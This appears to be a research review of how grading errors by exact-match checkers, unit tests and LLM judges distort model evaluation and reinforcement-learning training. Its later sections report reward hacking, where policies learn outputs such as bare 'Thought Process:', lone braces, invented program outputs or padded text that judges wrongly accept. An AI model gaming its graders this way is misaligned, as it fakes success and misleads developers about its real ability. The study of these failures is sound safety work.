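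Feng and colleagues showed that grading by exact match can lead researchers to choose worse confidence scores. In their pilot study, two models answered questions from three datasets and stated their confidence in each answer. For each pairing of model and dataset, the researchers used exact-match verdicts to choose among the stated confidence, several adjusted versions of it, and a constant that ignores the answer. They then tested the chosen options on 141 new answers that people had also labelled. The chosen options' Brier score was 0.239 lower (better) than that of the stated confidence when judged by exact match, but 0.103 higher when judged by the human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

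An identity explains the reversal. Let a and b be the probabilities that two versions give to an answer, s the grader's verdict and Y the correct one. The difference between their squared errors under the grader is

(a − s)² − (b − s)² = a² − b² − 2s(a − b)

Replacing s with Y gives the difference under the correct verdict. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

−2(a − b)(s − Y)

The grader shifts the comparison by the average of this term over all answers. A negative value favours version a. An answer contributes nothing if the grader grades it correctly or if the two versions give it the same probability.

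In one example from the study, the model answered correctly with a stated confidence of 1.00, which an adjustment lowered to 0.72. Exact match rejected the answer because its wording differed from the reference. With a = 0.72, b = 1.00, s = 0 and Y = 1, the shift is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56 in favour of the adjusted confidence. Under the correct verdict, the squared error is 0 for the stated confidence and about 0.08 for the adjusted one. Under exact match, the errors are 1.00 and about 0.52, so the adjusted confidence looks much better even though it is the worse estimate for this answer.

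Strict errors always favour the version that gives the rejected answer the lower probability. Exact match made only strict errors in the pilot, so all its errors had this effect. It measured the models' accuracy at about 48%, compared with about 82% under human grading. An adjustment fitted to such verdicts reflects an error rate far higher than the models' real one, and testing it on more of the same verdicts seems to confirm that rate. By the same identity, lenient errors favour overconfidence.

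In practice, the versions chosen by exact match would make the system abstain too often. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8, they would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 than the stated confidence would, but only 8 more wrong ones. That would be a net loss even for a developer who considers a wrong answer four times as bad as a correct one is good. At a threshold of 0.9, where a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the chosen versions did better than the stated confidence, but that result depended on 19 answers with a stated confidence of exactly 0.9.

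The evidence for a full reversal is limited, because only the pilot study shows a large one. Feng and colleagues repeated the study with 255 new questions, and the version selected by exact match was only 0.017 worse by the human labels, with an interval that included zero. In a third test, on the 998 EVOUNA answers, selecting by exact match gave the constant, which was 0.042 worse than the best option. The direction was the same in all three tests.

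A better grader reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. All three LLM judges made the same choice as people on the pilot answers, but on the 255 new questions they chose adjusted versions that people's labels ranked lower. Their overall error rates would not have predicted which choices they got wrong, because errors affect the choice only where the two versions differ. For one model and dataset, a five-point judge consistently chose the wrong version. When the researchers shuffled its errors at random among answers with the same human label, it chose wrongly in only 8% of the shuffles. Shuffling didn't change the number of errors, so the wrong choice was due to which answers the judge had misgraded.

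### What developers and benchmark owners report

Readers can tell how far to trust such claims only if the people who publish them describe their graders. Gao and colleagues published how often their two judges agreed with people, but agreement does not show whether a judge's errors are lenient or strict. If a model is right 60% of the time, a judge with 86% agreement could give it any score from 46% to 74%, and a judge with 98% agreement could give it any score from 58% to 62%.

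Some releases omit even the grading method. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and models trained by reinforcement learning. The releases reported 17 multiple-choice results on subjects outside the training domain. For 13 of these, a program extracted the answer from the model's text, and one came from the probabilities the model gave to each option. The developers did not explain how they obtained the other three. Even when developers name the method, readers may still need to know exactly where in the model's text the program looks for the answer, as the ARC-Challenge results show.

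Lyu recommends naming the checker and reporting how often it finds any answer in the base model's responses. Fetanat recommends reporting the base model's score under each grader. Developers can calculate both figures before training begins. At that stage, they can still treat a surprisingly low result as a warning about the checker.

The research group Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs, even though the evaluation programs used different prompts and settings. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, and a program can usually extract the chosen letter. But Epoch AI warns that when a second language model grades the answers, as on the factual benchmark SimpleQA, the choice of that model can have a sizable effect on the score.

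## Reinforcement learning with randomly wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, a grading error can push the model towards a wrong answer or away from a right one. The harm depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern. In the simplest case, errors are random, so the grader accepts each wrong answer with one fixed probability and rejects each correct answer with another, regardless of the question or how the model writes its answer. Real graders rarely behave this way, but most of the theory and many of the experiments assume they do.

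### From a verdict to an update

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular with its R1 model. One step works as follows:

1. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
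3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's "advantage".
4. The trainer adjusts the policy so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The Dr. GRPO variant subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Trainers often add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from, and clipping, which limits how much one update can change the policy.

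### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Suppose that a share p of the answers in a group are correct, and that the grader has lenient rate l and strict rate s. A correct answer earns 1 − s on average and a wrong one earns l. The gap between them is 1 − s − l, which is Youden's J. The group's average reward is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)l, or l + Jp. Subtracting it gives the average advantage before any division:

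- correct answers: (1 − s) − (l + Jp) = J(1 − p)
- wrong answers: l − (l + Jp) = −Jp

A perfect grader would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both advantages by J.

If half the answers in a group are correct, and the grader has a lenient rate of 0.3 and a strict rate of 0.1, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.3. The group average is 0.6, so the advantages average +0.3 and −0.3, where a perfect grader would give +0.5 and −0.5. The signal is 0.6 times as strong, which equals J.

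These are averages, and the grader's mistakes cancel out only over many answers. In any single group, a correct answer that the grader rejects gets the same negative advantage as a rejected wrong answer, so the trainer makes it less likely by the same amount.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under a perfect grader and σ̃ is the standard deviation under the real one. The table applies this formula to the same grader.

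| Share of answers correct | Signal left after subtracting the average | Signal left after also dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes little difference on questions of medium difficulty, but it makes random errors more harmful on hard and easy ones. With a perfect grader, the rewards on a hard or easy question are nearly all the same, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the few exceptions. Random errors keep the standard deviation large, so the exceptions are magnified much less.

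Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify grading errors. If all eight answers are correct, a perfect grader produces no update. If the grader wrongly rejects one of them, that answer's advantage is (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 = −2.65, the most extreme value possible in a group of eight.

### A threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what these updates do over a whole training run. In their simplest model, b is the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly, and η is the learning rate. It changes at the rate

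−η × (J / σ̃) × b²(1 − b)²

Every term except J is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear over time. If J is zero, the policy drifts with no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. In theory, then, random errors with a positive J affect only how fast the policy learns, not its final behavior. The policy must still answer the question correctly sometimes, because at b = 1 the expression is zero and there are no correct answers to reinforce.

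Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They graded each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the grades at random to produce the error rates they wanted. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Lenient rate | Strict rate | Problems solved after training |
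|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The near-total loss at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a grader that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which exceeded the length limit and automatically got a reward of 0, lowering J further.

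The claim about the end point has less support. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, when none of the policies trained on flipped verdicts had caught up with the one trained on clean verdicts, and the researchers leave open whether they would have. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that using more compute on two small Qwen2.5 models did not close the gap on GSM8K. But the extra compute went into more answers per question, which makes each update less noisy but does not strengthen the average signal, so it is not quite the same as training for longer.

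On an easy enough task, a model trained for longer with random grading errors may still reach the same score as one trained without them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, with random error rates of 20% and 50%. Moderate error rates delayed learning but made little difference to the final score. The one exception Gupta and Joshi note is that OLMo3-7B finished with a lower score when the grader rejected half of its correct answers.

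Some evidence also comes from errors that nobody injected. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used weak unit tests to train models from three families. The tests passed some faulty programs but still had a positive J. As the theory predicts, training did not amplify the lenient errors, but in two of the families their share stayed flat instead of disappearing.

### Are lenient errors worse than strict ones?

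The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, in favour of the grader that makes only strict errors. Rad and colleagues conclude that lenient errors are especially dangerous and link the result to their formula for the late stage of training. But that formula implies the opposite, because under it wrong answers die out faster when the strict rate is zero.

The early stage of training explains the result better. The untrained policy was wrong about 87% of the time, so a 70% lenient rate affected many more answers than a 70% strict rate did. At the policy's initial accuracy of 12.8%, the factor J × σ/σ̃ gives a signal of 0.52 with the strict errors and 0.23 with the lenient ones. The problems that the policy never solved make the difference larger. When all eight answers are wrong, a grader with only strict errors rejects all of them and produces no update. A grader with a 70% lenient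 rate gives mixed rewards in 94% of such groups, and each of those groups updates the policy in a random direction.

By the same formula, the advantage reverses for a policy that is right 87% of the time. Lenient errors are therefore more harmful than strict ones at equal J when the training questions are hard for the policy, as they usually are at the start of training. Nobody appears to have run the matching experiment on easy questions.

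### Forty percent of questions flipped

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the best-known evidence that training tolerates random errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the reward of every answer, which gives lenient and strict rates of 40% each and a J of 0.2. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test, the policy's accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for a policy trained on correct rewards.

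The errors reduced a gain of 71 points by about 4, but another experiment in the same paper suggests they did more harm than this implies. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "first, I need to". That policy peaked at 70.21%, before its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about correctness. Correct rewards peaked 5.6 points higher than the phrase reward, and flipped rewards 1.8 points higher, so the errors removed about two-thirds of the benefit of grading the answers. All three figures are peaks, which favours unstable runs.

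Not every model was this tolerant. Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% flips, though more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to its weaker reasoning. A policy that is seldom right also gets a weak average signal, as the table for GRPO showed. The theory tracks only that average and omits the random movement around it, which could ruin a policy before the signal accumulates. The 50% setting fits that explanation, because the Qwen policy collapsed even though J was zero and the theory predicts no systematic change.

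### Losses of up to 30.7 points

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses when they flipped rewards answer by answer. They used Dr. GRPO with five answers per question, a small KL penalty and no clipping, and scored the policies after ten passes through the training data.

| Model | Test | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
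| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% | – |

The losses range from 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 30.7 for Llama-3.2-1B. They do not match Lv's results, where Llama was the fragile family. J also does not predict the losses well across models. At a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing.

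El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, random errors lower the accuracy that training converges to, because the penalty stays the same size while the reward signal shrinks. The proof is sound, but this effect probably does not explain these losses. With the experiments' penalty weight of 0.01, their formula gives a converged accuracy above 99% even at a J of 0.1, for any question that the starting model solves at least 1% of the time. Unfinished training and unstable updates are more likely causes.

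Part of the damage may come from the lack of clipping. In a shorter test with Llama-3.2-1B, adding standard PPO clipping raised accuracy under random errors by about 6 or 7 points at each of three error levels. That test did not include a run with correct rewards, so clipping might have helped just as much without errors.

### Correcting the gradient

If random errors distort the reward in a known way, the trainer can try to undo the distortion. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

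The backward correction replaces each reward with (reward − lenient rate) / J, which makes the average reward 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for benchmark scores applied to individual verdicts, and it requires both error rates. The forward correction keeps the rewards unchanged and weights each answer's contribution to the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader. It requires only the strict rate, s. Weighting accepted answers by s and rejected ones by s − 1 produces this average direction, as the table shows for a lenient rate of 0.3 and a strict rate of 0.1.

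| | If accepted | If rejected | Average, correct answers | Average, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected reward | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Backward correction | 1.17 | −0.50 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Forward weights | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

With the forward weights, correct answers get no push on average and wrong ones get a negative push. Since the probabilities of all answers add to 1, making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely. The lenient rate affects only the size of the push. To estimate the strict rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and the forward correction learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

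It is less clear that the corrections remove errors. GRPO already subtracts the group average, so the backward correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues describe this as effectively a change in learning rate. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the factor cancels, because the standard deviation grows by the same amount. El Mansouri and colleagues point this out and add an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

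Their results need careful reading for the same reason. Under standard GRPO, the backward correction alone should change nothing, yet with one reward model the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8% when it was added. The researchers take this as evidence that the correction is harmful without the extra adjustment. But by their own algebra the two runs used the same updates, so the 3.7-point drop is more likely to be chance variation between runs. The full method's gains over uncorrected GRPO were smaller than this drop, at 2.2 to 2.8 points.

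The gains under Dr. GRPO were often larger. At a J of 0.5, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5%, above the 65.7% it reached with no errors. Cancelling errors should not, by itself, beat training without them. Multiplying the reward signal by 1/J also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which may explain some of the improvement.

The rates are also hard to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of GSM8K's training questions, about 1,500, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. By their bound, this gives an estimate of J that is within about 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. But altered numbers may be easier for a grader to spot than a policy's real mistakes. Also, one pair of rates for the whole dataset cannot correct for errors concentrated on certain questions.

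### Wrong references that match the model's mistakes

A faulty reference answer produces errors of that kind. Suppose four of eight answers to a question are "12", which is correct, three are "15" and one is "9". If the stored reference is "15", the grader rejects all four correct answers and accepts three of the four wrong ones. The strict rate on this question is 100%, the lenient rate is 75%, and J is −0.75. Training makes "15" more likely every time the question comes up.

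If the reference were "407" instead, the grader would reject all eight answers and the policy would learn nothing from the question. As *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* explains, a label influences training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it. The harmful references are those that repeat a mistake the policy tends to make. The reference for the Omni-MATH problem about mn − 1 could be one of them, since a policy that stopped at the same four pairs would earn the reward, while one that also found (9, 2) might not.

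An overall J can hide these questions. If a tenth of them had references like "15" and the rest had perfect ones, J for the dataset would be about 0.83. GRPO compares answers within one question at a time, so it would reward the wrong answer on that tenth, even though a J of 0.83 would suggest only slightly slower learning.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested references of this type in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by replacing correct ones with wrong answers from a language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, performance fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, and the policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when all of them were wrong. The forward correction suits such references poorly because a single strict rate cannot describe a dataset in which the grader is right on some questions and reversed on others.

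Zhu and Kang also challenge earlier reports that models can learn to reason from entirely wrong references, arguing that the datasets behind those reports were contaminated. When researchers build wrong references from a model's rejected answers, some of those answers are actually correct and were rejected because of strict errors. Gupta and Joshi put the share of correct references at 16.4% in one such set. A policy trained on that set would get correct rewards on about one question in six.

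### Errors shared within a group

Even when the reference answer is sound, a grader that misjudges one answer to a question is likely to misjudge others. If the reference is π/4 and the policy usually answers in degrees, a checker that cannot convert the units rejects nearly the whole group. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement across groups of eight answers that found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 (0 would mean that errors are independent, and 1 that the grader is either right on all eight answers or wrong on all eight). With that correlation, eight verdicts average out errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each question is.

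The effect of a given strict rate on training depends on how correlated the errors are. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers independently, the policy learns from every question at about nine-tenths of full strength. If it rejects all the correct answers on 10% of questions, the average signal is the same, but the policy learns nothing from those questions, however long it trains on them.

Errors shared by all answers to a question are sometimes less harmful than errors on individual answers. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected individual flips to do little more than slow training. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues found the opposite with unit tests. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0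 to 4.7 points. Groups in which every answer deserves the same reward may explain the difference. Flipping such a group as a whole leaves its rewards identical, so GRPO still makes no update. With individual flips at 10%, more than half of all groups of eight correct answers end up with mixed rewards, and the trainer then penalises correct answers at random.

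## Grading errors that a model in training learns to trigger or avoid

A systematic error depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a format or a phrase, so the policy can change how often it happens. Suppose a checker rejects correct answers written as decimals. Training then rewards correct fractions but not correct decimals, so the policy shifts towards fractions and the strict errors disappear. Now suppose a judge accepts any answer that contains "therefore". Wrong answers with that word get the same reward as correct ones, so training makes the word more common and the lenient error rate rises.

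An exploitable error is a systematic lenient error that the policy triggers often enough for training to reinforce the answers that trigger it. The rate of lenient errors before training poorly predicts the damage they will do, because training changes the answers that the grader receives.

### Arithmetic with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers knew the correct verdict for every answer and could add whatever errors they wanted. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. They set the difficulty so that both models answered roughly 20% of questions correctly at the start. The table gives each policy's accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

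| Planted error | Kind | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that use displayed formulas | Strict | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack displayed formulas | Strict | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Lenient | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | Lenient | 66.9% | 50.8% |
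| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Lenient | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Lenient | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The strict errors mostly delayed learning. The policy first dropped the format that the grader rejected, then learned the arithmetic almost as well as it would have with a perfect grader, but OLMo lost about 9 points in one of the two cases.

Most of the lenient errors made accuracy plateau early, after an initial rise. With the numeric tolerances, the lenient rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, the answers within nearly every group received the same reward, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. The "python" error made accuracy collapse to far below its starting level. Egashira and colleagues saw the same patterns in three repeats with different random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo.

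A plateau does much less damage than a collapse. Given 16 attempts at each sum, the Qwen policy trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of the sums at least once, compared with 91.0% for the policy trained without errors. The "Certainly" policy could still do the arithmetic, but less reliably. The "python" policy solved only 4.0% of the sums.

In the most extreme test of strict errors, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. The strict rate began near 100%, so J was near zero. Random errors at that rate would have prevented learning, but both models found ways around these errors, though few developers would want either habit. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved. OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language-detection program stopped classifying them as English.

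A policy cannot write its way around a grader that rejects every answer in some subject.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why some trigger words were so much worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage an answer would have received from a perfect grader. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. The group's average reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage in this group is +0.58 if it appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears in two wrong answers.

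The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show how conditional advantage and initial frequency work together.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
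| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to appear alongside sound work, and it spreads with correct answers until the grader accepts nearly everything and accuracy plateaus. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to appear alongside bad work. If it is common at the start, training reinforces the bad work and the policy collapses. If it is rare, correct answers spread first and the phrase fades.

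The last two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage but led to opposite outcomes. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy trained with it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Its lenient rate at the start was only about 13%, which gives a J of about 0.87. If the errors had been random, learning would have been slightly slower.

The two words in the first experiment fit this account. "Certainly" typically opens an ordinary worked solution, so the policy added the word and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", the policy instead learned to write a Python-like program followed by an output block containing an invented number. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave about −33. The grader accepted these answers, and they replaced the real arithmetic. As a result, Qwen scored 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared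 with 85.6% when trained with a perfect grader.

A formula from Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, helps explain why initial frequency matters. Suppose the grader accepts two different answers to the same question, which the policy gives with probabilities p₁ and p₂. In a simple policy with separate parameters for each question, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ changes at a rate proportional to

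(p₁ − p₂) × (1 − V)

where V is the share of the policy's answers that the grader accepts. The more common answer pulls ahead, and the change stops when the grader accepts everything. OLMo began with about 16% of its answers correct. "Reason step by" started almost level with correct answers, while "let me verify" started far behind. A real language model shares its parameters between questions, so the formula is only a rough guide.

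Whether a policy learns to exploit the error also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the error. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that depends on whether answers are truly correct, which does not change with the grader's acceptance rate. A simpler explanation is that an invented answer earns an average reward of about 0.5, so doing the arithmetic earns more reward once the policy gets more than half of its sums right. Doing the arithmetic can never earn more than an invented answer if the trigger works every time.

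### Tolerance on one side of the right answer

A tolerance around the right number still gives the policy an incentive to aim at that number. Egashira and colleagues removed this incentive by accepting only the half of the range above the right answer, or only the half below it. The halved range contained fewer wrong answers, so the initial lenient rate was lower. The policies still ended up less accurate than with the full range, especially OLMo.

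Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers vary by a few units around their average. With a tolerance of 10% on both sides, the grader accepts 90 to 110, and the policy earns reward most reliably when its average answer is 100. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, a policy that averages 100 loses its reward whenever an answer falls slightly short. An average of 105 earns reward more reliably, so training favours answers that are too high. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

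Even a symmetric tolerance can do more harm to a model that already does the task fairly well. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%, where accuracy reached a plateau. The cascade that Xin audited uses that same tolerance. The model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses left little incentive for exact answers.

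### One wrong answer that works on many questions

Li and colleagues varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, which an error rate does not measure. They trained a very small language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. The model answered each question with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each question, the grader accepted the correct product and one wrong string, so the lenient rate was always 1 in 99. In some runs every question had a different accepted wrong string, and in others all 64 questions shared one.

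In theory, neither arrangement should favour the wrong string. If a trainer maximises reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). The correct answer and the accepted wrong answer receive the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. A policy that starts with 40% correct answers, 10% accepted wrong answers and 50% rejected ones would approach 80% correct and 20% wrong as the penalty shrinks.

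Real training departed from this ideal. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share averaged 2.5% when each question had its own wrong string and 16.0% when all questions shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

The difference comes from shared parameters. A policy that gives a wrong string on one question also tends to give it on others. If the grader rejects the string on most of those questions, training makes it less likely everywhere, including on the question where the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts it on all of them, training makes it more likely everywhere. When Li and colleagues gave each question separate parameters, the effect disappeared.

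The 16.0% average depends heavily on one of the ten runs, which reached 56%. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting value. At the next higher learning rate, the shared string became dominant in every run. Shared errors tended to grow more than separate ones at all the learning rates at which training converged, but whether they grew in absolute terms varied.

Li and colleagues propose this as a reason earlier studies disagree, and it fits several of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, training did not amplify the errors of leaky unit tests, which accept different faulty programs on different problems. By contrast, a judge that accepts a contentless phrase usually accepts it on many questions. Error counts may not show this difference. In the same experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

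### A policy that wrote only "Thought Process:"

A natural grader produced one of the most extreme collapses. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions and used Qwen2.5-72B to compare each response with the reference answer. They used a basic policy-gradient method with a small KL penalty. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved far from its starting point despite the penalty.

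The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The rest were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

The policy had already learned phrases that open a solution, so it only had to stop after one rather than discover unusual text. Such a response is always wrong, so its conditional advantage is negative, and it was presumably rare at first. Based on the arithmetic experiments, it should have faded. But the sums were easy enough for correct answers to spread quickly, while these questions may have been harder to answer correctly than to answer with a phrase that earned a reward nine times in ten. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that policies able to tamper with their own evaluator do so most readily when legitimate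 rewards are scarce.

### An accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 examples of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o. They used it to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

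They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with this combination of graders. As an independent check, they periodically had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, while the reward based on GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. Math-Verify rejected these answers, but the fine-tuned judge then accepted them.

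The researchers repeated the experiment on two other training sets. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests for the first two sets, and the score on GPQA-Diamond for the third. The "other judge" is the same small model without fine-tuning in the first row, and General-Verifier in the others.

| Training set | Before training | Math-Verify alone | With the other judge | With the fine-tuned judge |
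|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

Rechecking rejections with the other judges raised scores by about 2 to 4 points, so the rule-based checker's strict errors did hurt performance. With the fine-tuned judge, the policy gained almost nothing in the first case and did worse than with Math-Verify alone in the other two. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage.

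Accuracy on fixed data could not predict this, because ordinary answers include few, if any, lone braces. Probes don't reliably predict it either. The judge accepted empty symbols at similar rates before and after fine-tuning (24% and 30%) and accepted gibberish half as often afterward, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version.

Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy did not exploit the original judge because it was too weak, but chance could also be the reason. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, even though the runs differed only in random seed. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

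A policy that exploits grading errors can get worse gradually rather than collapse suddenly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that mark medical answers against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score on an independent medical test peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. With a stronger judge, the test score kept rising.

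A model in training can also find exploits that a tester might not think of. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs until the LLM judge accepted them by mistake. The researchers stopped this by adding a general check of the output's style.

### Errors that policies did not exploit

A policy cannot exploit a trigger it never produces. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the error that ruined the two base models had no effect on it. Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that accepted any answer within a certain length range. The lenient rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the error only delayed training. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, close to the length the policy's answers reached anyway.

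One grading error can keep a model from triggering another. When the grader rejected answers in English and also accepted "Certainly", Qwen answered in Chinese and so never used the trigger word. The same two errors made OLMo, which had kept writing in English, collapse completely.

Some judges also remained reliable during training. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o's grading, and the policy's score on a competition test was still rising at step 550. This was one run, but it lasted longer than it took the fine-tuned judge to fail.

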